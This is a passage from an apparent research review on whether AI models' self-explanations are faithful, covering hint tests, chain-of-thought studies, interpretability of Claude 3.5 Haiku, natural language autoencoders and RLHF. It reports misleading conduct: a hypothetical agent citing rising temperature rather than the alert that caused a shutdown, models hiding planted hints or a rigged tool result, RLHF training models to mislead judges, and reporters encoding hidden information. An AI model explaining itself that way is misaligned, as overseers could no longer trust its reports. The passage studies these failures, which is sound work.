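They compared three prompts. The first asked only for the edit. The second kept the model's original verdict in the conversation. The third, which they call rationale-guided, told the model to list the words responsible for its verdict and then change only words on that list.

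The rationale-guided prompt produced the most human-looking edits in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. Its effect on faithfulness was mixed, although Kalyvas and colleagues write that it lowered faithfulness. It produced more flips than the plain prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations, and its average flip rate was 63%, against 62% for the plain prompt. The trade-off between human-looking edits and faithfulness is clear only in the three largest Qwen models.

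| Qwen model and task | Flips, plain prompt | Flips, guided prompt | Human overlap, plain prompt | Human overlap, guided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, reviews | 80.9% | 73.9% | 40.1% | 44.7% |
| 32B, reviews | 92.0% | 82.4% | 42.5% | 60.2% |
| 72B, reviews | 94.0% | 82.9% | 54.3% | 59.8% |
| 14B, statements | 84.4% | 83.8% | 46.6% | 53.3% |
| 32B, statements | 94.7% | 90.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |
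| 72B, statements | 93.7% | 92.0% | 49.3% | 51.0% |

In every row, the guided edits matched people's choices better and reversed the model's verdict less often. Someone who chose between the two prompts by how sensible the explanations looked would have picked the one that produced less faithful explanations. Some of the differences are tiny, but the two largest models show drops of around ten points on film reviews.

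The guided edits in all six rows also changed less of the text, and a smaller edit may be less likely to flip a verdict whichever words it changes. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare edits of the same size. Size can't be the full explanation, though, because the largest Llama model showed no trade-off. Its guided edits were also smaller and more human-looking, but on film reviews they flipped the verdict more often (89% against 82%).

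Larger models scored higher on both standards. With each doubling in size, flips rose by about 12 percentage points and human overlap by about 3. On film reviews, averaged over the three prompts, the smallest Llama model flipped its own verdict 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Kalyvas and colleagues infer that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their decisions. That is plausible, but larger models are also better at rewriting a bad review as a good one, and a complete rewrite would flip the verdict without showing which words had mattered. The models are from 2024, and it is unknown whether the trend continues in much more capable ones.

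These results are consistent with the view that a competent model can often give an explanation that is both satisfying and correct. Pushing the model towards one of these standards without checking the other may then make its explanations less satisfying or less correct.

### Steps that look important and steps that are

A chain of thought can run to hundreds of steps, so a reader has to decide which ones to pay attention to. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared the steps that seem important with those that changed the outcome. They stopped a model's reasoning at each step and let it continue from there 50 times, counting how often it reached the same final answer. The importance of a step is

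A = Q − V,

where V is the chance of reaching that answer just before the step, and Q is the chance just after it.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that read like routine self-checking. It first wrote that it had perhaps made an error in the problem's setup and should check again, which changed nothing. It later wrote that the error was perhaps in the coordinates of point A, which raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

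Only about 2% of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote without its extended reasoning mode changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps, and scored the results on a scale where guessing would earn about 0.02. Because the measurements of importance are noisy, even a perfect judge could have scored only around 0.6. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that. Training helped mostly on responses with wrong final answers, where trained judges scored about 0.3. They scored no more than 0.1 on responses with correct final answers.

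The other 98% of steps may still have been useful, because Du and colleagues measure only whether a step took the reasoning somewhere new. If a model would write a necessary calculation every time, V already reflects it, and its importance comes out as zero.

Du and colleagues used the same method to study planted hints in more detail, giving a small reasoning model 100 forum posts about people's behaviour. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that changed the likely verdict, compared with only 15% with a hint, because the model had usually settled on the hinted verdict before it began to reason. In those cases, mentioning the hint would have made the reasoning more informative, but the rest of the text would still have had almost no effect on the verdict.

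### When the reasoning does the work

Reasoning seems to matter more when the task is hard. Jia and Mu took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. They might change a 2 to a 7 or insert a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. If the model still reached the right answer, that step hadn't determined it.

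| Test set | Gemma's usual accuracy | Wrong answer after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the mathematics questions and arguments in the others. They therefore made the same kinds of change to easy and hard tasks, and found that difficulty mattered far more than the type of error. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases when the arithmetic was hard, while altered arguments did so in only 6.5% of cases when the mathematics was easy.

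"Hard" here means hard for the model. Gemma was misled in 54% of cases on questions about global facts, which need knowledge more than reasoning, and in only 8% on high-school psychology. A model's right answer may be easier to change when the model is unsure of it. Some of the wrong answers on hard puzzles may also have been unrelated to the altered step. But Du and colleagues found the same pattern without altering any steps. Their models' reasoning nearly always contained at least one consequential step on competition mathematics, and less often on easier problems.

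If a model rarely gives wrong answers after a step in its reasoning is altered, it may have ignored the text, or it may have read the text carefully and caught the mistake. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases by having a language model classify the correct continuations, but the share classified as ignoring the altered step ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions they gave it. A version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason was misled less often on all the tasks, perhaps because it checked its work.

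If the pattern holds generally, chains of thought are least trustworthy for decisions a model could make without them. For example, an agent doesn't need to reason to shut down a rack when an alert sounds, so whatever it writes beforehand may have no effect on the decision.

### Is chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation unless somebody has checked it by other means. They define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. They examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought, and estimate that 217 relied on them as a true account of what the model was doing. For papers on medicine, the figure was 14 out of 35. A language model did most of the sorting, though people checked the results for medicine, law and finance,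 and autonomous robots.

Zaman and Srivastava, the main critics of hint tests, object that these tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation is spread over many parts working at the same time, so any explanation in words has to leave some of it out. They also object that testers who mark reasoning as unfaithful because it omits one chosen factor are imposing their own view of what matters, and so are judging plausibility rather than faithfulness.

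The first objection is partly right, because failing to mention a cause is not the same as stating a false one. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. When the researchers substituted an invented name, it did so in only three. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request, but in 27 of the 30 responses its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him. The reasoning about *Phineas and Ferb*, however, gave fame as the reason for including the show, but fame was not why it appeared in every story.

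Barez and colleagues, however, require a chain of thought to include only the factors that made an important difference. They cite Fleisher's defence of idealisation and accept that it need not describe every internal computation. A hint that changed the answer is an important factor, and the tester knows that it changed the answer from running the model with and without it, so Zaman and Srivastava's second objection seems mistaken. Omissions can also be harmful. The data-centre agent's remark about the temperature, for example, was true but left out the alert.

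Zaman and Srivastava reasoned that if models omit hints only for brevity, some attempts at the same question should mention them, so they measured the chance that at least one of k attempts would. For one model and the professor hint, that chance reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would also reach that figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. Users normally see only one explanation. For the less open hints, extra attempts made little difference to the small models' results. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as a sign that the measure separates incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, but it could also mean that the models almost never mentioned those hints.

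Their stronger evidence concerns whether the reasoning has any effect. They compared the probability p of the hinted answer in different conditions:

- direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

"Hinted reasoning" here means reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that does not mention it. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, and sometimes larger than the direct effect. The reasoning therefore moved the models towards the professor's answer even when the hint was no longer in the prompt. This is evidence against the view that such reasoning is only added after the decision and plays no part in it.

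Reasoning that affects an answer may still not explain it to a reader. Someone who sees arguments for option B will assume that the model found them convincing, and will expect it to choose B whatever the professor thinks. The arguments did contribute, but the model produced them because of the hint. Reasoning can also affect an answer regardless of what it means. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models failed certain problems but solved them when allowed to produce meaningless filler such as dots, apparently because the extra text gave them more computation.

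Behavioural tests also have difficulty showing whether the thing a model reports on has itself changed. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models an impossible task and had them rate their discomfort from 1 to 7 as they worked. They could use a tool that was described as clearing strain but did nothing to help with the task. After using it, they reported 1.17 points less discomfort on average, although no attempt succeeded. The ratings did not track progress on the task, but Szeider acknowledges that they might have tracked some internal state that the description had altered. The models' outputs alone can't show whether they did.

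Barez and colleagues agree with their critics that chains of thought are worth reading. A monitor can detect misconduct even if only some of the evidence appears in the text, and a model may be unable to plan something complicated without writing part of the plan down. A written plan to deceive the operator is therefore a good reason to stop an agent, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the agent is honest, especially if the deception would have been easy.

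## Studies that compare stated reasons with the computation inside

Researchers can't settle every question about a model's explanation from its outputs alone, but they can also look inside the model. A language model passes text through many layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can read these numbers, change them and see what the model does next.

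### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared the method it described for adding two numbers with the one it used internally. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

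The model's activations are difficult to read because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. To find out what the model had done, the team therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the original but has 30 million "features" in place of the neurons. Each feature is active only occasionally, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The team then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, and drew these influences as a graph. To label the arithmetic features, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active.

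The graph for 36 + 59 showed two pathways working in parallel. One estimated the sum roughly. Features for numbers of about the right size led to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and then to one for sums near 92. The other pathway found only the last digit, but exactly. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" led to a feature for sums that end in 5, as if the model had memorised the addition table for single digits. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two pathways together give the answer.

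A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the team tested it by altering features in the original. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit pathway shut down, the rough estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. This is the expected answer if the model added 9 to itself and kept the size of the sum the same. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so they warn against reading too much into the exact figures.

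The answer of 98 doesn't rule out the method the model described, because a pupil who misread 36 as 39 would also get 98 while carrying the 1 as usual. The rough estimate is better evidence against that method. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the units, since 3 and 5 make only 8 without the carried 1. In the model, the estimate of 92 hardly changed when the last-digit pathway shut down, so it did not depend on a carry from that pathway.

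The team also found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in text that contains no sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can predict the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The model's stated method justifies its answer well. Each step is valid, a reader can check it, and together the steps prove that the sum is 95. But someone who took this method as the cause of the answer would make wrong predictions about the model. The school method implies that sums with a carry are harder, but with two parallel pathways, difficulty should depend more on how good the rough estimate is. For instance, an estimate of 90 would not settle whether a sum ending in 5 was 85 or 95.

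Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in the conversation itself, to check whether the model had switched to the school method there, and found the same features. They explain the mismatch by how the model acquired the two abilities. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through a process that adjusted its connections until it predicted text well, and nothing in that training required its explanations to match its method of adding.

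### Attempts to find the same thing elsewhere

The comparison between stated and actual methods rests on one exchange with one model, but other researchers have studied how models add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a long dispute over whether models follow an algorithm or use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many rough rules that each help a little. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do something in between, since it combines rough rules into a procedure that works.

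*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a general addition circuit in the open model Llama-3.1-8B that resembles Haiku's. The circuit represents numbers as positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 5, 15 and 95 share a position on the circle with period 10, which records only the last digit. The circles with longer periods help determine the number's size. The same circuit can add months, which the model first translates into ordinary numbers.

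Researchers who looked for a carry have had mixed results. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying a model's internals, tested whether a Llama model contains a carry variable like the one in textbook addition. When it swapped activations between a sum with a carry and one without, the carry seemed to appear in the middle layers, but the test failed completely when it used random pairs of sums instead.

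Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that simple classifiers could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, another open model. Dalton then tried to change the carries, using pairs of sums in which switching one carry should change only one digit of the answer. On 64 such pairs, one method produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the fully trained model and 1.6% of the time in an earlier version. Another method never produced it.

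Information about carries can therefore be present in a model even when nobody can show that the model uses it. In the original case, there is good evidence that two parallel pathways contributed to Haiku's answer, but weaker evidence that no carry-like step did, because the graph captures only part of the computation.

A carry may also matter more when the model writes it down before answering. Dalton let Olmo write out its working, then blocked its access to particular statements in it. In the fully trained version of Olmo, blocking statements about carries disturbed the later steps more than blocking comparable random statements. Haiku described its carry only after answering, so the description could not have affected the answer.

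Another finding by Lindsey and colleagues has been harder to reproduce. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were active at the line break, before it began the line ending in that word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that interventions on small open models had an effect of the same shape, but that no method could find the features for the planned word. It notes that reproducing the effect is not the same as finding the circuit behind it. Finding the features may require larger models, or the small models may work differently.

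### Why a self-explanation can miss the cause

When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again on the whole conversation, which now includes the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that this new computation need not use whatever drove the earlier one. The model may construct a plausible explanation from the question and answer alone, as an outsider would. For example, anyone shown 36 + 59 = 95 could give the school method as the explanation without knowing how the model got the answer.

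When an explanation omits the cause of an answer, the computation that produced the explanation may never have used that cause, or the cause may have influenced it without appearing in the text. The wording is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to look inside the model to tell them apart. Eftekharizadeh tried this with a planted hint, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, no more than 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the hint.

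Eftekharizadeh argues that the usual kinds of internal evidence don't show that the hint influenced the explanation, because each could have a cause unrelated to the hint. He therefore pairs each kind with a control.

| Evidence that the explanation used the hint | Another reason it could arise | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the model carry most of the effect | These parts matter for writing any text | Test other parts of the same kind and general importance |
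| Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Copy activations from a run with a different hint or a neutral text |
| A pattern in the activations reveals the hint, and editing it changes the explanation | The model stores the information without using it, and the edit merely disrupts the text | Edit a pattern found in the same way after scrambling the labels that say which hint was present |

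The relevant result is the difference between the two effects:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control.

In one model, a pattern in the activations predicted the hint almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and editing that pattern had the largest effect in the study. Editing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which contained no information about which hint was present, reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. Many researchers would have accepted the original result as proof because the edit had a larger effect than editing a random pattern of similar shape.

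None of the evidence from the three main models passed its control. A fourth model passed one test, but the real and control edits differed in size, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the hint's influence is "not established", but not that it is absent, since a model could use the hint by a route that nobody tested.

This standard seems reasonable for anyone who wants to treat an explanation as a report of what happened, but an explanation could meet it and still be incorrect. If the data-centre agent's alert affected the wording of its remark about the temperature, perhaps by making it sound more urgent, the alert would have influenced the explanation, but the operator would still be misinformed.

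### Translating activations into prose

Researchers could bypass the model's own account by translating its activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attempt by Anthropic researchers to do this with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to recreate the activation.

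If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training reduces the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation).

Guessing the mean every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

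This score doesn't measure whether a description is readable English or true. The team therefore first trained the verbaliser on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a text. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its initial style. In some early runs without this initial training, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

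The descriptions have led to some useful discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, Russian appeared repeatedly in the descriptions long before the reply began, and they suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

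In another case, the team gave the model a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's. A graph of the kind used for the addition case supported this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 points from each conversation and counted the conversation if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. More than 5% of conversations were counted in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never voiced suspicion. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were also counted, and both were about designing tests.

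The descriptions also contain many falsehoods, including invented quotations and sources that the text never mentions. The team found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. They advise treating the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is more basic than invented details. They imagine a description that says an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The listed words identify the activation, and may be all the reconstructor needs. The claim about softening bad news explains what the activation does, but nothing in the training checks that claim. If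 the verbaliser had written instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would have changed only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. A researcher could test the original explanation by suppressing the activation and seeing whether the model delivers bad news more bluntly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which seems to show that the score rewards truth. However, they tested only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about what the model was doing with it. Deleting a false claim close to the topic also did more harm than deleting an irrelevant one. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this if the score rewards closeness to the topic, since true claims about a text are usually the closest.

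The developers' better answer is an experiment that changed the model's behaviour. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. The team took a description of the relevant activation and changed "rewarded" to "penalised". They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The team had edited only the wording about the reward, but the model's choice of number shifted in the direction the description implied.

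Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but say it is unclear whether the activation was a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. That is fair, but the distinction may not matter to an engineer who wants to know whether information about rewards affects the model's answers. The main limitation is that the original result depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

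Their objection is stronger for hidden motives. The advice to check a description by other means works for a stray reply in Russian, because researchers can inspect the training data. It is hardest to follow for concealed aims and unspoken suspicions, which safety researchers most want the tool to find. For example, when the team made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions never mentioned testing more often and usually mentioned it less. The same would have happened if the activation tracked only how artificial a prompt looked, rather than a suspicion of being tested. Giving the model convincing evidence that an artificial-looking request came from a real user might separate these two explanations.

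Natural language autoencoders therefore avoid some of the problems of self-explanation and recreate others. The verbaliser sees one activation and not the conversation, so it has less material for making up a story, and nobody rewards it for pleasing its readers. But it first learns to imitate another model's guesses about what a model would plausibly be thinking, so its descriptions may sound sensible partly because they come from sensible guesses. Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the identifying and explanatory parts separately, and marking an explanation as a hypothesis until somebody has tested it by intervention.

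### Maps that survived the loss of the model

In 2018, researchers found a simpler version of this problem in saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image mattered most to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the classifiers had learned. A map that explained a classifier should then have changed a great deal.

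Some maps hardly changed. Those produced by guided backpropagation still traced the object's outline, much as an edge detector does without any trained classifier. People had found these maps convincing, probably because they would expect a classifier to rely on an object's outline. Other methods, including plain gradients, passed the test.

A natural language autoencoder should do better on this kind of test, because a description that ignored the activation would be useless for reconstructing it. But depending on the model is necessary for an explanation to be correct, not sufficient. The data-centre agent's remark about heat names the wrong cause, yet it might well disappear if someone scrambled the agent's weights.

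### When measures of correctness disagree

Any test of correctness assumes that researchers know what a correct explanation has to get right. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how little the model's output changes when one keeps only the features that the explanation cites, and comprehensiveness measures how much it changes when one removes them. Infidelity, which applies to explanations that give each feature a numerical score, measures how badly those scores predict the effect of changing the input.

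To illustrate the conflict, suppose that a new data-centre agent receives readings showing heat, smoke and an alert. The table gives the chance that it shuts down the rack when someone removes some of them.

| Readings that remain | Chance of a shutdown |
|---|---|
| Heat, smoke and alert | 90% |
| Smoke and alert | 85% |
| Heat and smoke | 60% |
| Heat alone | 60% |
| Alert alone | 20% |

"Heat" is the better explanation by sufficiency, since heat alone preserves a 60% chance of a shutdown and the alert alone only 20%. "The alert" is better by comprehensiveness. Removing it lowers the chance by 30 percentage points, whereas removing the heat lowers it by only five, because smoke and an alert together nearly make up for the loss. Both results are correct, because sufficiency measures what could have produced the shutdown with little help, while comprehensiveness measures what the shutdown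 depended on in the circumstances.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves open which changes to the input to compare, what counts as a good result for each, and how to combine the results. They argue that the purpose of the explanation, the rules of the institution and ethical considerations can justify these choices. They apply this to the notices that American lenders send when they refuse credit, examining a procedure that a US bank had proposed for selecting the reasons. The legal setting supported some of the procedure's choices but left others without a clear justification.

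This doesn't make correctness a matter of taste. In the original data-centre case, heat alone never caused a shutdown and removing it never prevented one, so the alert was the cause by both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The two measures give different results when several factors interact, and an explainer then has to say which question the explanation answers. Otherwise, a company could pick whichever measure supports its preferred explanation.

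An explanation can also give more or less detail. One could explain Haiku's answer of 95 by saying that it added the numbers, that it combined an estimate with a last digit, or that particular features activated others. All three can be correct descriptions of the same process. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* notes that even the names of features are simplifications. When researchers speak of "the" feature for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, they are grouping several representations with slightly different contents.

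The claim that the model used the school method can't be defended in this way. Carrying the 1 is as detailed a step as estimating the size of the sum, and the evidence suggests that the answer didn't come from carrying the 1. If the model had said only that it added the numbers, its explanation would have been correct but would have told the questioner very little.

### Whether people can understand the mechanism

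Even if researchers find the right mechanism, people may not be able to understand it. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook are hopeful that people can. They argue that explaining an AI system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, which people need to know to judge its safety. They recommend the strategies biologists use to find out how the parts of an organism work together. A joint Neuronpedia post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations also compares AI models to organisms, because nobody designed the mechanisms inside either.

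In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi hold the underlying assumption that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is, roughly, the conjecture that people can understand the explanations that matter. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true. That gives researchers a reason to hope the conjecture is true and to work as if it were, but it isn't evidence for the conjecture.

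The addition case provides some evidence that a correct explanation can also be satisfying. The model estimated the size of the sum, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two. This explanation fits into a sentence and is much closer to what happened than the school method, and many people would find it more interesting.

But Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. Even in those, they removed minor features from the graphs, grouped others by hand, and captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Their method also treats as fixed the attention patterns that determine which earlier words the model draws on, so it missed an important step that took place there in one of their own examples. Addition is a favourable case because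 researchers know the right answer to every sum and can run all 10,000 of them, whereas no such list exists for loan decisions.

The failures could mean that the tools are too weak or that some mechanisms have no short description, so a quarter is a poor estimate of how much people could ever understand. Better tools might raise the figure, while a stricter standard for insight would lower it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information in a model is "unverbalizable". For example, a model might be unable to describe a hidden trigger for its bad behaviour, even though other methods could detect the trigger.

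Scale is a more immediate obstacle. Šekrst and Geld note that tracing a graph takes a lot of human work for each prompt, while people use a commercial model billions of times a day. Natural language autoencoders are quicker to read, but their developers find it impractical to apply them to every part of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent can produce that much text in a single task.

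People do not always need to know the mechanism, however. The data-centre operator can mute the alert to find out what the agent responds to, without knowing anything about the agent's layers, because its behaviour depends on one simple factor. When a decision depends on thousands of small influences, the most anyone can honestly offer is a summary with a statement of how much it leaves out.

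## What training and design do to the two standards

Developers shape a language model's explanations largely through what they reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. A rater who only reads an explanation can reward it for being convincing, but can't check whether it accurately describes the model.

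### When the pleasing answer pays more

Suppose developers train the data-centre agent on ratings of its explanations. Raters give the temperature story 0.9 out of 1, because heat is a sensible reason to shut down a rack. They give the alert story, which is true, only 0.4, because it makes the agent seem careless. Training on these ratings will favour the temperature story, even if nobody intended that and the agent has no motive to deceive.

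Now suppose the developers test a fraction c of the explanations, for instance by muting the alert, and subtract a penalty P for each false one they find. The average rewards are

- temperature story: 0.9 − cP
- alert story: 0.4

so honesty pays when cP is greater than 0.5. With P = 5, the developers must test more than 10% of explanations. With P = 1, they must test more than half.

This assumes that a test always detects a false explanation. If tests detect only a share d, honesty earns more when cdP exceeds 0.5, so with P = 5 and d = 0.5 the developers must test more than 20% of explanations. If a test is poor enough, honesty earns less however often they use it. For example, if testers picked a random episode from the log and checked whether the temperature story fits it, they would find a mismatch only 5% of the time. Even if they did this for every explanation, the average penalty would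 be 0.25, below the 0.5 needed, and the temperature story would still earn more.

The developers could also make the correct explanation more appealing, which would reduce the testing needed to enforce it. For example, the agent might give the alert as the cause and the heat as a justification. If raters gave this answer 0.7, the developers would need to test only a little over 4% of explanations, assuming the tests always worked.

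All these figures assume that the agent cannot tell which explanations the developers will test. If the developers test only explanations of shutdowns, training could produce an agent that is honest about shutdowns and gives pleasing reasons for everything else.

### Approval and persuasion

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect of training real models on human approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had between three and ten minutes to judge solutions to programming problems and answers to questions about long passages. RLHF made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passage questions and 18 for the programming problems.

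That experiment concerned arguments for false answers and did not test whether RLHF makes a model's account of its own behaviour less accurate. In the same year, Agarwal and colleagues argued that pursuing plausibility might make such accounts less accurate, and named RLHF as one source of models' plausible explanations, but they did not measure the effect.

Later evidence is more favourable to RLHF. Mayne and colleagues examined copies of the open model Olmo 3 from successive stages of its development. Their results suggest that its explanations became more faithful during post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by McMillan and colleagues in which RLHF improved faithfulness in some settings. Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026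 in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

These findings are compatible, because post-training can make a model better both at describing what it usually responds to and at defending its mistakes. Training for approval doesn't have to make explanations less correct, but it does little to keep them correct when raters cannot check them.

### What the model knows and what a person would believe

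The general form of this problem comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's report for the Alignment Research Center, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what a camera would show after each possible plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. Some plans may be too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place.

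To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones.

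At least two quite different reporters would pass that training. A "direct translator" translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person who saw the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: still there? | Human simulator: still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
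| Obvious theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft with hidden tampering | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can supply reliable answers only for the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so more examples of the same kind would not separate the reporters. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues asked about facts in the outside world and set aside claims about what an AI is trying to do, so their problem differs slightly from explaining an action. A reporter could honestly answer that the diamond was gone without being able to explain why the system chose that plan. But training an agent to explain itself raises the same difficulty. A human simulator would give "The temperature was rising" as the reason for the shutdown, because a person watching the temperature readings would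 believe that.

### Replies to the problem

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, and how each family of proposals might fail.

One family of proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, so this seems to favour the direct translator. But a reporter could also earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the answers that fit the video.

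Other entrants suggested rewarding answers that help a second AI system, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Natural language autoencoders later used a similar idea. The reporter could defeat this reward scheme by hiding information in its choice of words. Entrants proposed ways to prevent that, such as allowing only a few possible answers. The Center then had to imagine subtler codes, hidden in answers to questions on which people had no firm view.

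Another approach penalises reporters that draw on many parts of the predictor, because a human simulator needs the predicted video, while a direct translator might need only a few facts about the diamond. But working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer parts than working out what is true.

The Center wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so it kept looking if it could conceive of even one failure. Its counterexamples do not show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

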